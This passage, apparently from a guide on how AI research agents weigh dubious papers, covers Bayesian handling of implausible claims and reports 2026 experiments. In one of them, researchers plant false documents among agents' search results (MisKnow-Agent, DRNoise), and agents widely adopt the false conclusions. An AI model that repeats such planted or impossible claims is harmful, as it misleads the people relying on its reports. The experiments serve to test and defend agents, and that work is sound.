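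The agent should not add the authors' country as further evidence, because the classifier may already have picked it up through wording and topic, and the agent would then be counting it twice. If the agent used the 36% as its base rate for Chinese papers, it would be confirming the classifier's flag with the classifier's own disputed output. Checks of sequences, images and arithmetic don't depend on where the authors work.

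If the agent mentions the flag in its report, it should say what the flag measures, for instance that the abstract resembles those of retracted paper-mill papers. Calling the paper fake would accuse people who, on these figures, may well be innocent. The absence of a flag offers only limited reassurance, particularly for a recent paper, because the classifier learned from mills that mostly worked before language models were common. Scancar and colleagues left out clinical trials, so their screening could not have caught the Frass trial, which was not a mill product in any case.

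## How much an implausible mechanism should count against a paper

Stock phrases and reused images can reveal an unreliable paper whatever it claims, and an implausible claim is also a reason for doubt. A chemist who reads that a remedy with no active ingredient added six months to cancer patients' lives will doubt the trial before looking at the figures. An agent can do the same, but it needs some idea of how much to doubt, because scientists have also laughed at claims that turned out to be true.

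### What "impossible" can mean

People use "impossible" and "implausible" for several different things, which call for very different amounts of doubt.

Homeopathy contradicts well-tested science. Makers commonly mix one part of a substance with 99 parts of water or alcohol, shake it, and dilute the result the same way until they have done 30 rounds, which dilutes the substance by a factor of 10⁶⁰. Even a mole, a generous starting amount, has only about 6 × 10²³ molecules, so on average less than one is left after the twelfth round. Homeopaths also hold that diluting and shaking make a remedy stronger, which, as *Working with patients' treatment expectations* notes, contradicts basic physiology. If they were right, much of chemistry and pharmacology would have to be wrong, and drug makers test both every day. Before seeing a paper's evidence, a reader can reasonably give a claim like this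 a 1 in 1,000 chance of being true, or far less.

Aspirin, by contrast, had an unknown mechanism until 1971, when the pharmacologist John Vane explained how it worked. Bayer had sold it since 1899. Nothing doctors knew during that time ruled out an effect on pain, since an aspirin tablet contains a substance that can act on the body. An unknown mechanism justifies only the doubt that any untested treatment deserves. Most candidate drugs fail, so the starting chance that one works might be 1 in 10.

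A result can also be merely unfamiliar to the reader. Hume's 1748 essay *Of Miracles* describes an Indian prince who refused to believe the first reports of frost. Hume thought the prince reasoned correctly, but pointed out that frost was "not contrary to his experience". The prince had never been anywhere cold, so he had no evidence about what cold does to water. An agent that finds a result unfamiliar in this way has reason to look it up, but not yet to trust the paper less.

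A reader can spot an arithmetically impossible result, such as a mean of 4.40 from 23 whole-number ratings, without any background knowledge. But the treatment may still work, so the error casts more doubt on the report than on the claim that the treatment works.

Some results are possible but far out of line with other data. According to Retraction Watch, the Austrian investigators noticed that stage IV lung cancer patients in the Frass trial's homeopathy group reported a much higher quality of life than the general population. Such a result would be just as odd in a trial of chemotherapy.

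### Hume, Bayes and Jaynes

Hume's argument about miracles applies to any report of something improbable. If someone says a dead man came back to life, Hume asks whether it is more probable that this happened or that the witness "should either deceive or be deceived". Testimony can establish a miracle only if its falsehood would be even more miraculous.

Millican (2025), in *Weighing Up Hume's 'Of Miracles'*, credits Hume with seeing that base rates matter, but shows that Hume's rule fails for lotteries. Suppose a lottery has 10,000 tickets, and the newspaper prints the wrong winning number one week in 100. It reports that ticket 4,217 won. A misprint (1 in 100) is far more probable than a win for that ticket (1 in 10,000), so under Hume's rule the ticket's owner should not believe the report. But the owner should be 99% confident that the report is correct, because a misprint could have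 produced any of 9,999 wrong numbers and would rarely produce this one.

Millican's repaired rule compares the probability of the event with the probability of a false report of *that particular event*. The repair matters for scientific papers. If a laboratory measures an unexpected melting point, few errors would have produced exactly that value, and nobody had a reason to invent it. A false report that a harmless remedy prolongs life is more likely, because many people hope the claim is true and many kinds of error would seem to confirm it.

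Bayes' rule puts the comparison into numbers by multiplying the starting odds, called the prior, by the likelihood ratio, as with Agent A's flags. Knowledge about mechanisms belongs in the prior.

In *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*, a section of the textbook *Probability Theory*, the physicist E. T. Jaynes uses the rule to explain why extraordinary data can fail to convince a reasonable person. He discusses an experiment in which Gloria Stewart tried to name cards by telepathy. With a one-in-five chance on each card, 37,100 guesses should have produced about 7,420 hits. The experimenters reported 9,410, which is 25.8 standard deviations higher. If the only possibilities are chance and telepathy of exactly the observed strength, the data favor telepathy by about 10¹³⁶ to 1. Jaynes had put the prior probability of telepathy at about 1 in 10 billion, which is not nearly low enough to offset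 that ratio.

Jaynes was unconvinced, because the calculation leaves out every other explanation for the report. Someone could have kept poor records or left out Stewart's bad days, Stewart could have used a hidden mirror, or the experimenters could have made up the results. Jaynes calls all of these "deception", whether deliberate or not. They explain the score as well as telepathy does, and Jaynes thought each was more probable beforehand. The data therefore rule out chance but don't change the odds between deception and telepathy, so a higher score would only make deception more certain.

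In the 1950s, the chemist George Price proposed in *Science* that fraud explained the telepathy results of Joseph Rhine and Samuel Soal. An editorial on the exchange, *Extrasensory Perception*, replied that a conflict with accepted science makes such claims highly improbable but does not rule them out. Price apologized to both men in 1972. Six years later, Betty Markwick reported that Soal's records of an earlier subject contained extra digits, most of which corresponded to hits.

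Jaynes points out that "a person may tell the truth and not be believed", even though the doubters are reasoning correctly. This happened to Jaynes and a student, G. L. Bretthorst, when they developed a way of estimating frequencies in noisy signals that improved resolution by orders of magnitude. Jaynes writes that people would have believed a 50% gain at once. Instead, colleagues found it easier to believe that the two were charlatans. They won the doubters over by giving away the program so that anyone could try it on their own data.

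### One study and three studies

Suppose a claim has a prior probability of 1 in 1,000, or odds of 1 to 999. A study with 80% power finds the effect at p < 0.05. That result is 0.8 ÷ 0.05 = 16 times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false, so the odds become 16 to 999, a 1.6% chance that the claim is true. With a threshold of 0.001 and the same power, the ratio is 800 and the chance rises to 44%. Strong statistical evidence therefore seems able to make up for an implausible mechanism.

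They can do so only if chance is the sole way for a false claim to get a positive result. Suppose that 3% of studies would report a positive result whatever the truth, because somebody invented the data, contaminated the samples or mislabeled the groups. That is the usual estimate for paper mills in biomedicine, though here it has to cover honest mistakes as well. The probability of a positive result at the stricter threshold is then:

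if the claim is true: 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.8 = 0.806

if the claim is false: 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.001 ≈ 0.031

The likelihood ratio falls from 800 to about 26, and the chance that the claim is true falls from 44% to 2.5%. A smaller p-value would barely help, because even with perfect power and a p-value of zero, the ratio could not exceed 1 ÷ 0.03, or about 33, and the chance could not exceed 3.2%. Ioannidis's bias term limits the ratio in the same way.

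Independent studies can outweigh an implausible mechanism. Two such studies raise the chance that the finding is true to 40%, and three raise it to 95% by multiplying the odds by about 17,600.

| Chance before any study | One study, p < 0.05, no fabrication or error | One study, p < 0.001, no fabrication or error | One study, p < 0.001, 3% positive regardless | Three independent studies, 3% positive regardless |
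|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 94% | 99.9% | 96% | above 99.9% |
| 1 in 10 | 64% | 99% | 74% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% | 44% | 2.5% | 95% |

The three studies must be independent. If they come from one laboratory that would have reported success regardless, the chance that the claim is true is about 1.7%, no better than after a single study. Unpublished failures can lower it further. A failed study of the same design cuts the odds to a fifth of what they were, so if seven other teams tried, failed and published nothing, the claim would be less probable than it was before any of the studies, despite the three successes.

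Using the same numbers, an agent would give a paper a 3% chance, before reading it, of being one of the studies that come out positive whether or not their claims are true. If the paper then reports a 1-in-1,000 claim at p < 0.001, that chance rises to about 95%, because such a result would rarely arise any other way. For a claim that had an even chance of being true, the figure is only about 7%. At the ordinary 0.05 threshold, the figure for the implausible claim is about 38%, because chance then explains most of the false positives.

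The 3% figure varies. Hume counts an interest in the outcome as a reason to doubt a witness. The journal's proposed retraction notice for the lung cancer trial raised a conflict of interest, because doctors had been marketing and prescribing homeopathic medicines during the trial. Frass (2025), in *Frass Response to the Decision to Retract*, objects that conventional doctors who also do research are often in the same position. This is a fair reply to the charge of misconduct, but enthusiasm for a treatment can still make errors in its favor more common. If 20% of studies in some field came out positive even when the claim was false, three independent successes would raise the probability of a claim from 1 in 1,000 to only about 7%.

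### Homeopathy

An agent that applied this to the Frass trial in 2020, starting from a generous prior of 1 in 1,000, should have ended with a probability of a few percent at most. The Austrian findings in 2022 should have brought that back to the prior or below. The journal's 2024 correction included no new patients, so it gave little reason to raise the estimate again.

However, homeopathy has many other trials, some with positive results. In a BMJ blog post, the chair of an Australian working party describes starting with an "I don't know" attitude, remembering that few people once believed bacteria cause ulcers. After 57 systematic reviews covering 176 studies of 68 conditions, the chair found no convincing effect beyond placebo. With that many trials, a few would reach p < 0.05 by chance.

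Shang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *The Lancet* in 2005 after analyzing 110 placebo-controlled homeopathy trials. They used funnel plots, which set each trial's effect against its precision and look lopsided when small trials with disappointing results go unpublished. A Discover article points out that their plot for conventional medicine looked lopsided too. Homeopathy trials thus show how many positive results researchers can produce when the treatment contains no active ingredient. That number is not small, and the same causes can affect trials of other treatments.

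### Bem's precognition experiments

In 2011, the psychologist Daryl Bem published nine experiments on precognition in a leading journal. In the best known, participants guessed which of two curtains hid a picture, and the computer chose the curtain after they guessed. They were right 53.1% of the time when the picture was erotic (p = 0.01) and did no better than chance with other pictures. No accepted theory allows an event to affect a choice made before it.

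A reader who gave precognition a 1-in-1,000 chance should still have put it below 3% after reading Bem's precognition paper. Its nine experiments came from one laboratory, so they were not nine independent pieces of evidence. The data could also have been misleading without being fabricated, because flexible analysis tends to produce effects that show up in only one category of picture, as one of Bem's did.

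The early replications pointed the same way. Ritchie, Wiseman and French (2012), in *Failing the Future*, repeated another of the nine experiments three times, with 150 participants in total, and found no significant effect (p = 0.83). Bem, Tressoldi and colleagues (2016), in *Feeling the future*, pooled 90 experiments from 33 laboratories in 14 countries and calculated odds of billions to one in favor of an effect. But pooling helps only if the errors differ from one experiment to the next, and the pool could not include unreported experiments, so this may not be the independent replication that the table calls for.

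Kekecs, Palfi and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the value of research studies in psychological science*, ruled out the other explanations in advance, as Jaynes says advocates must. Fifteen people who favored the ESP interpretation and 14 who opposed it agreed on the protocol. Every guess went to a public repository as participants made it, and outside auditors watched the process. The hit rate was 49.89%.

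*Metascientific replication project with the advanced meta-experimental protocol* (Walleczek, von Stillfried and colleagues, 2025) reports three studies with 26,483 participants in total. In the first, participants guessed slightly worse than chance, at 49.48%. The researchers planned a second study to test this unexpected deficit and confirmed it, at 49.65% over 127,000 trials (p = 0.013). The deficit disappeared in a third study of 217,800 trials, where participants scored 50.07%. The researchers conclude that a false positive is the more plausible explanation. An agent that had stopped after the second study would have found a prediction made in advance and confirmed in a tightly controlled experiment. But if the agent had started with a prior probability of 1 in 1,000, a result at that level would have raised the probability of the claim to only about 6%.

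Bem's paper also changed how psychologists saw their own field. *Why Most Research Findings About Psi Are False* recounts that Bem had used methods that many social psychologists use. Anyone who was sure precognition didn't exist had to ask whether those methods had produced other false results. Some of the resulting suspicion was indiscriminate. Kekecs and colleagues describe a survey of psychologists about 21 social science experiments that a large project was about to repeat. On average, 26% of the psychologists had given a finding that later held up at least an even chance of failing.

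### Arsenic in DNA

In December 2010 *Science* published a paper by Felisa Wolfe-Simon and colleagues on a bacterium that seemed able to use arsenic in place of phosphorus, including in its DNA. All known life needs phosphorus, and chemists objected at once that bonds between arsenic and oxygen break far too easily in water to hold a DNA strand together. A simpler explanation was that the samples contained some phosphate. Retraction Watch's *After 15 years of controversy, Science retracts 'arsenic life' paper* (2025) reports that *Science* published eight technical comments on the paper, and that two papers in 2012 described failed attempts to repeat the work. The journal retracted the original paper in July 2025.

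On the model above, a reader who started at a probability of 1 in 1,000 would have moved to 2.5% when the paper came out. Two failed replications, each cutting the odds to a fifth, would have brought the reader back to about 1 in 1,000 by the end of 2012. The retraction added almost nothing new, because the editors relied on evidence that had been public for 13 years. An agent that waited for the retraction before doubting the paper would have trusted it throughout that time.

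Most of the authors objected. The editors found no fraud, but said that *Science* now also retracts papers whose experiments do not support their key conclusions. The authors replied that they stood by their data and that disputes over interpretation are normal in science. One of them, Ariel Anbar, said that the replications had not faithfully reproduced their conditions and that they had answered the contamination argument years earlier. He accepted that one reading of the data "runs up against well-established principles". If Anbar is right about the replications, each should count for less than a fivefold cut. But Bruce Alberts, who edited *Science* when the paper appeared, asked why the authors had not done the obvious experiments in the years since, and a claim that starts this low needs new support to stay at 2.5%.

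The case also shows that "deception" in Jaynes's sense doesn't imply dishonesty. Everyone involved may have been honest, and an agent can say the result is probably wrong without accusing anyone.

### Implausible claims that proved right

Jaynes notes that educated people in Laplace's youth wrongly dismissed meteorites as folklore. In 1807, after two Yale professors investigated a meteorite fall in Connecticut, Thomas Jefferson reportedly said it was easier to believe that "two Yankee Professors would lie". French scientists had changed their minds a few years earlier, when they could examine the stones from a fall at L'Aigle. Diaconis (1978) retells the Jefferson story in a critique of ESP research to warn critics that they can miss a real phenomenon.

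Barry Marshall and Robin Warren reported in the early 1980s that a curved bacterium, now called *Helicobacter pylori*, lived in the stomachs of almost all their patients with ulcers. Most specialists blamed acid and stress and assumed that nothing could live in the stomach for long. Few people had tested that assumption, unlike the chemistry that homeopathy contradicts, and pathologists had occasionally seen bacteria there since the 19th century. A prior of 1 in 20 that the bacterium caused ulcers would have been defensible. One good trial in which antibiotics stopped ulcers from returning would have raised that to about 58%, and a second to 97%. Several such trials had appeared by 1994, when a panel at the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics. A calibrated reader would have been unconvinced in 1983, undecided a few years later and persuaded by the early 1990s.

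The prion hypothesis followed a similar path. In 1982 Stanley Prusiner proposed that scrapie, a fatal brain disease of sheep, spreads through a protein with no genes of its own. Biologists believed that anything infectious had to carry DNA or RNA. But researchers already knew that the scrapie agent survived radiation that destroys genetic material, and in 1967 the mathematician J. S. Griffith had described how a misfolded protein might make others misfold without breaking any law of chemistry. The strongest support came in 1993, when researchers found that mice without the gene for the protein resisted the disease.

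Alfred Wegener argued in 1912 that the continents had once been joined, citing matching coastlines, rocks and fossils. The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys correctly calculated that the forces Wegener proposed were far too weak to move a continent. But the continents had moved anyway, by a process that geologists worked out in the 1960s. Refuting a paper's explanation for an effect refutes the effect only if no other explanation is available. No other explanation is available for homeopathic remedies, since any explanation has to work through what is in the bottle. Other explanations for continental drift were still possible, so a reader who gave it a 1 in 1,000 chance because of Jeffreys's calculation would have been overconfident.

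People also adopted treatments that worked long before anyone could explain them. James Lind tested citrus fruit on sailors with scurvy in 1747, nearly two centuries before chemists isolated vitamin C. Ignaz Semmelweis cut deaths in a Vienna maternity ward in 1847 by having doctors wash their hands in a chlorine solution, before germ theory was established. Many doctors rejected the practice, partly because they saw no reason for it to work. An agent that required a known mechanism before accepting a result would have made the same mistake.

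These stories are a biased sample, because people retell the ones in which the claim proved right. Scientists announced N-rays in 1903, an abnormal form of water called polywater in the 1960s, and cold fusion in 1989, and the doubters were right each time. Other people could check the successful claims, and the checks kept succeeding, so an agent can look for that pattern. For example, any hospital laboratory could grow Marshall's bacterium, but nobody has found a way to tell a highly diluted remedy from the water used to dilute it.

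### Trials alone, or plausibility too

Doctors disagree about whether plausibility should count at all when good trials exist. Evidence-based medicine ranks evidence by how well the study design guards against bias, with randomized trials and reviews of them at the top and reasoning from physiology near the bottom. The neurologist Steven Novella and the surgeon David Gorski call their alternative "science-based medicine", which also counts prior plausibility. They argue that trials of remedies that cannot work will keep producing occasional positive results, and that evidence-based medicine has no way to discount those results.

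There is a strong historical argument for ignoring plausibility. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, because irregular heartbeats predict sudden death. The reasoning was sound, and the drugs did suppress the irregular beats. But when researchers later ran a large randomized trial, more than twice as many patients died on two of the drugs as on placebo.

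Trials alone can also settle the homeopathy question, according to *Homeopathy*, a German review article for doctors. It concludes that there is no valid evidence for an effect beyond placebo, and that reaching this verdict doesn't require discussing the conflict with natural laws. In one of its examples, a 1997 study in Munich, individually prescribed remedies did no better than placebo against headaches. A verdict based on trials may persuade people who don't accept the chemistry.

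But other reviewers have used the same method and reached a different answer. Hamre, Glockmann and colleagues (2023), in *Efficacy of homoeopathic treatment*, reviewed the existing meta-analyses of placebo-controlled trials and concluded that homeopathy has positive effects beyond placebo. One of these reviewers works for the organization that publishes the US homeopathic drug standards. Mathie, Ramparsad and colleagues (2017), in *Randomised, double-blind, placebo-controlled trials of non-individualised homeopathic treatment*, found a benefit when they pooled all usable trials, but no significant benefit in the three they judged reliable. If reviewers consider only the trials, their conclusion about homeopathy depends on which trials they trust. A reader who also considers plausibility doesn't have to make that choice, because mostly weak trials of an inert remedy would be expected to show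 a small average benefit.

Separating support from contradiction resolves much of the dispute. A plausible mechanism is weak evidence that a treatment works, as the heart drugs show. Most drugs that reach human trials have a plausible mechanism, and most of those drugs fail. But a contradiction with well-tested science is strong evidence against a treatment, and the heart drugs example doesn't change that. An agent can therefore ignore an attractive mechanism when good trials exist and still count a contradiction heavily against a paper. An unknown mechanism should hardly count against it at all. Those who prefer trials alone still worry that doctors may present fashion or prejudice as "well-tested science", as Semmelweis's opponents did. An agent can guard against that by naming the specific principle a claim would violate, so that readers can dispute it.

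### When the prior comes from a language model

The most serious objection to letting an AI agent do any of this is that its sense of what is plausible comes from the literature it has to judge. A model that has read dozens of publications repeating the Frass survival figures may find them less surprising than it should. Paper mills can have the same effect, since reading a thousand fabricated papers linking single genes to cancer outcomes makes the next one look ordinary.

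This is a good reason to distrust a model's intuitions about a narrow topic, but a much weaker reason to distrust the chemistry that makes homeopathy implausible, which rests on the work of many laboratories with no stake in the question. Where the agent has no such outside support, it would do better to start from a general success rate, such as the share of similar claims that later studies confirmed, than from how familiar the claim sounds. The paper under judgment, and anything that merely cites it, should not count toward the prior.

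A model's knowledge stops at some date, so a correct discovery made afterward can look like an error. The model can also miss a later retraction. One trained before July 2025 would have learned that the arsenic paper was controversial, but not that it was retracted. Searching helps with both problems, but it helps more to distinguish claims that contradict established results from claims that are merely unfamiliar. If the agent cannot name the established result that a new claim violates, it is in the position of Hume's prince and should look for newer work before doubting the claim. If it can name one, wrongly doubting the claim only delays accepting it. With a prior of 1 in 1,000, the agent would accept the claim after about three independent supporting studies. Even with Jaynes's prior of 1 in 10 billion for telepathy, eight would be enough in theory, though a reader would need to be almost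 certain that the eight shared no flaw. No amount of evidence can raise a prior of exactly zero, so an agent should not use one.

Language models learn which statements are common, so they may also mistake rarity for falsity. A true report of something rare, such as a patient with a disease that only a few dozen people have, looks unlike most of what they have read. Millican's lottery example applies here, and the agent should ask how often people would falsely report this particular thing. Few doctors invent a case of a specific rare disease, but false reports of cheap cures are common, so the same degree of surprise should count a little against the case report and a lot against the cure.

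None of this solves Jaynes's problem, since a reader can have good reasons to doubt someone who is telling the truth. Jaynes and Bretthorst got around it by letting people run the program themselves. When a paper comes with its data and code, an agent can often do the same, and if the result holds up, there are fewer ways the paper could be wrong.

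## How research agents weigh dubious papers among sound ones

The checks described so far take one paper at a time, but a research agent writing a report works from notes on many papers, which may disagree. Several experiments from 2026 tested this situation by placing one unreliable source among others. The models could often identify the flaw or falsehood when they examined the source alone, but they repeated its claim anyway when they had to combine it with others. The experimenters invented both the sources and the claims, so it is harder to say how often this would happen with real dubious papers.

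### One analyst against three colleagues

In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) of Amazon ran the most detailed of these experiments. They had models read a workplace chat in which four sources give conflicting figures, then asked for a single best estimate. In the venture-capital version, the models estimate what share of its customers a company keeps. The senior partner guesses 85%, a bank reports 82%, another company says 80%, and the in-house analyst says 49%. A marketing version concerns the return on an advertising campaign, and a public-health version how common a disease is in a county.

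The analyst's message came in six forms. One gave only the number. Three added a sensible description of the method (18 months of sales records covering 2,400 accounts), with no statistics, valid statistics or impossible ones. The last two described a method full of technical terms that didn't suit the task.

In three chats, the analyst reported a statistic that the study described could not have produced. In the venture-capital chat, it was a 95% confidence interval of 48.97% to 49.03%. With 2,400 accounts the interval should run from about 47% to 51%, and an interval that narrow would require roughly ten million accounts. In the marketing chat, it was a p-value of 0.00003 for an experiment in 14 regions. There are only 3,432 ways to divide 14 regions into two groups of seven, so the test cannot produce a p-value below 1 ÷ 3,432, or about 0.0003. In the public-health chat, it was a correlation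 of 0.97 between two measurements too noisy to correlate above about 0.75.

Pradhan and Goley measured how far a model followed the analyst with the Source Preference Index, or SPI:

SPI = (model's estimate − consensus) ÷ (focal value − consensus)

The focal value is the analyst's figure, and the consensus is the average of the other sources. An SPI of 0 means that the model ignored the analyst, and an SPI of 1 means that it adopted the analyst's figure. In one run the consensus was about 82 and the analyst said 49. Claude Sonnet 4.5 settled on 52 to 55, and the midpoint of that range gives

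(53.5 − 82) ÷ (49 − 82) = 28.5 ÷ 33 ≈ 0.86

In that run, the analyst reported the impossible interval. Sonnet called the interval suspicious in its reasoning and wrote that "something seems off", but still gave the analyst's figure significant weight.

### Spotting the flaw and using the number

Pradhan and Goley tested six models: Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and the open-weight Qwen 32B and OLMo 3.1. They first showed each model the analyst's message alone and asked it to act as a statistical reviewer. All six identified the impossible interval at least 95% of the time. Five of them caught the impossible correlation in 75% to 97% of attempts, while GPT-5.4 caught it in only 20%. Nearly all of them missed the p-value. The models also criticized every valid message, much as the models in Thelwall's test found errors in most articles, so only how often they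 named the right flaw is informative.

In the chat, the models gave impossible statistics nearly as much weight as valid ones. Averaged over the six models and three scenarios, an analyst with no support from other sources had an SPI of about 0.11 when giving only a number, 0.56 when adding a method and valid statistics, and 0.51 when adding the same method and impossible statistics. Pradhan and Goley calculate that, beyond the effect of describing the method, the impossible statistics added 74% as much influence as the valid ones. Technical terms that didn't fit the question added almost nothing, so the models did judge whether the method suited the question, but they didn't check whether it could have produced the numbers.

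The 74% figure combines three quite different results. A second measure, the analyst's share of influence, compares how far the model's estimate moves when each source switches between a high and a low figure. If all four sources counted equally, the analyst's share would be 25%. These are the results for Opus 4.5:

| Scenario | Flaw identified when seen alone | Influence with method only | Influence with valid statistics | Influence with impossible statistics |
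|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venture capital | 100% | 60% | 72% | 60% |
| Marketing | 15% | 66% | 77% | 80% |
| Public health | 96% | 74% | 75% | 84% |

In the venture-capital chat, Opus, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 gave the analyst no credit for the impossible interval beyond what they had already given for the method. Pradhan and Goley argue that a rational reader should treat impossible statistics as no better than none, and the three models met that standard. A stricter standard could require them to give the analyst less credit, since someone who reports an impossible interval may have made other mistakes too. The marketing chat is weak evidence about whether models fail to use what they know, because they rarely knew that the p-value was impossible. The public health chat is the strongest evidence for the researchers' account. Opus caught the impossible correlation almost every time it saw it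 alone, but in the chat it gave the analyst more influence for that correlation than for a valid one of 0.71.

The models rarely voiced doubt in the chat. Another model judged whether the reasoning that five of them wrote before answering questioned the flaws (OpenAI does not show GPT-5.4's reasoning). The five questioned the impossible interval in 12% to 29% of venture-capital runs, and the other two flaws in at most about 6%. Even when they had raised a question, the three Claude models endorsed the analyst in 48% to 77% of venture-capital runs and 84% to 96% of runs in the other scenarios. These rates are approximate, because a person who labeled 100 of the same runs agreed with the judging model about questioning only 81% of the time.

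When a source disclosed a conflict of interest, the analyst's SPI changed by only 0.02 on average, compared with 0.45 for adding a sensible method and valid statistics. The disclosures were indirect, such as the analyst mentioning having built the same model when proposing the investment, but papers often disclose conflicts of interest no more clearly.

### Looking inside two models

Pradhan and Goley also examined the activations of Qwen and OLMo, the numbers a model computes while it reads. They used probes, simple classifiers that predict a property of the text from those activations, and trained each probe on one scenario and tested it on another to see whether it had found something general. A probe for whether the method suited the task transferred well, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.83 in Qwen and 0.92 in OLMo. A probe for whether the statistics were possible scored 0.52 and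 0.56, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. When the models read only the analyst's message, the same kind of probe separated possible from impossible statistics with average scores of 0.87 and 0.88. The researchers conclude that the models register the flaw in isolation and suppress it during synthesis.

The safer reading of the probe results is that neither model had a general sense of numerical consistency to draw on during synthesis, and perhaps not in isolation either. Some of the high scores in isolation come from probes that were wrong nearly every time. A probe trained on public health, for example, labeled the impossible venture-capital intervals as valid and the valid ones as impossible. Pradhan and Goley count this as successful separation because reversing the labels would fix it, but a model with a general representation of impossible numbers should not need the probe's labels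 reversed from one topic to the next. During synthesis, a probe trained and tested only on the venture-capital chats reached 0.995 in OLMo, so the model still encoded information about that interval, although the probe may only have been detecting the extra digits.

The researchers then traced which words drove Qwen's estimate. They scrambled the description of the method with random noise and restored the original activations one layer at a time to see when the original answer came back. The description mattered very little when most other sources agreed with the analyst and a great deal when none did, which is also when a reader most needs to check the paper. The curves for valid and impossible statistics were nearly identical. Reasoning before answering did not help the models tell the two kinds of statistics apart, and later stages of OLMo's training, including reinforcement learning,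 hardly helped either.

### Whether instructions to check help

Pradhan and Goley tried three added instructions. The first asked the models to think carefully and evaluate all sources critically, and they found no meaningful effect. The second asked the models to verify that each source's statistics were internally consistent. The third was a checklist covering the kinds of flaw in the experiment, such as an interval too narrow for the sample size. The researchers conclude that none of the instructions produced "selective discernment", because every model that lowered its trust in impossible statistics also lowered it in valid ones, which they call "blanket skepticism".

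Their own figures suggest otherwise. The table shows the SPI of an analyst with no allies, first with valid statistics and then with impossible ones, with the gap in brackets.

| Model | No added instruction | "Verify the statistics" | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 0.68 / 0.67 (0.01) | 0.63 / 0.43 (0.20) | 0.50 / 0.28 (0.22) |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72 / 0.64 (0.08) | 0.55 / 0.49 (0.06) | 0.42 / 0.19 (0.23) |
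| GPT-5.4 | 0.58 / 0.48 (0.10) | 0.43 / 0.29 (0.14) | 0.54 / 0.26 (0.28) |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.40 / 0.39 (0.01) | 0.37 / 0.35 (0.02) | 0.52 / 0.38 (0.14) |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0.71 / 0.65 (0.06) | 0.55 / 0.46 (0.09) | 0.81 / 0.70 (0.11) |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24 / 0.24 (0.00) | 0.20 / 0.20 (0.00) | 0.48 / 0.36 (0.12) |

Blanket distrust would reduce reliance on impossible and valid statistics equally, leaving the gap between them unchanged. Sonnet showed this pattern when told to verify the statistics, but Opus cut its reliance on the impossible ones by 0.24 and on the valid ones by only 0.05. The checklist widened the gap in all six models. GPT-5.4 remained almost as willing to use valid evidence, while Opus and Sonnet became much more reluctant to use it. OLMo and Qwen trusted both kinds of statistics more.

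The researchers are right that no instruction lowered trust in bad statistics without also causing false alarms, but a detector that raises some false alarms can still be useful. There are reasons for caution about the improvement, since a gap between averages doesn't show how often a model would get a single case right, and the checklist gave the models a strong hint about what to look for. Pradhan and Goley describe it as deliberately unrealistic for that reason. Some of its items are ordinary, however. Any paper that reports a proportion, a sample size and a confidence interval can be put through the interval check, and a few lines of code will do it more reliably than a model.

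### One false document in a research run

The chat experiment gave the models everything at once and didn't let them look anything up. Research agents can search, which might protect them because they can check surprising claims. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, tested this with a framework called MisKnow-Agent. They took 100 tasks from DeepResearch Bench and wrote a false conclusion for each, along with supporting documents that varied in style and in the apparent standing of the institution behind them. They then placed one or more of these documents among the agent's ordinary search results.

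One study ran two open-source agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, with three models each: DeepSeek-V4 Pro, Qwen3.5-397B and Intern-S1-Pro. No report reached the false conclusion without a planted document, but an average of 54.7% did when there was one. A report counted only if it endorsed the conclusion as its own, and the model that made this judgment agreed with human readers on 99.7% of a sample of 300 reports.

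Further documents added little. Adoption reached 61.0% with three and was slightly lower with five. The position of the documents in the search results made almost no difference either. The main influences were the following:

| What varied | Average share of reports adopting the false conclusion |
|---|---|
| Institution's standing | high 61.0%, medium 57.7%, low 46.2% |
| Style | research paper 61.0%, blog 53.0%, news article 44.0%, social media post 37.5% |
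| When the agent met the documents | before research 40.5%, during research 44.2%, just before writing 85.5% |

The timing of a false claim mattered most, because an agent that finds one early may later find something that contradicts or replaces it, which can't happen if the agent finds it just before writing. A paper found in the last search therefore needs as much checking as one found in the first, but it is likely to get less.

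The agent's design also mattered. DeerFlow, which passes retrieved documents fairly directly to the model that writes the report, adopted 67% of the false conclusions, and WebThinker adopted 55%. WebThinker splits the question into smaller ones, compresses what it finds and drafts section by section, so it probably loses some of the false evidence. Compression that removes a caveat about the Frass trial from the notes might also remove the trial itself.

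Google's Gemini Deep Research, a commercial product, behaved similarly when Zhu and colleagues supplied the documents as local files and left its web search on. It adopted 54% of the false conclusions when three documents came from high-status institutions, and 8% when they came from low-status ones. It reacted much more strongly to the apparent source than the open-source agents did. This may have protected it here, but it would also make a sound paper from an obscure university easy to ignore.

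Zhu and colleagues tried two defenses on DeerFlow. One instructed it to treat every retrieved claim as unverified until independent evidence supported it. The other added a second agent that checked the finished report claim by claim. Without either, DeerFlow adopted the false conclusion in 60% to 76% of its reports, depending on the model. The instruction lowered this to 37% to 57%, the second agent to 20% to 58%, and the two together to 15% to 62%. Using both worked best with DeepSeek and Qwen but did slightly worse than either alone with Intern-S1-Pro. The second agent searched the same collection as the first, so it could find the planted documents again and take them as confirmation.

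Zhu and colleagues planted no documents that were both surprising and true, so blanket distrust would have earned a perfect score. The experiment also cannot show how well models recognize false documents in isolation, because the researchers discarded or rewrote any document that was not judged misleading by all five of the search-equipped models used for vetting.

An agent that adopts a planted paper's conclusion isn't always reasoning badly. If 3% of papers are dubious, an agent that finds a relevant paper from a respected institution, and nothing against it, should usually believe it. But it is a mistake to stop there when a search could have shown that the method or event in the paper does not exist.

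### Stopping too soon

*DRNoise* (2026) looks more closely at when agents stop searching. It too has 100 tasks, each with an answer that the agent must piece together from several records. One asks which supplier held a current safety certificate on March 31, 2024 and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. Two separate sets of records lead to the answer. The researchers made a second version of each task by adding only one ordinary-looking summary that gives a wrong answer, in this case the wrong supplier.

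| Model | Correct without the false summary | Correct with it | Tasks first solved correctly, then answered with the false value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |
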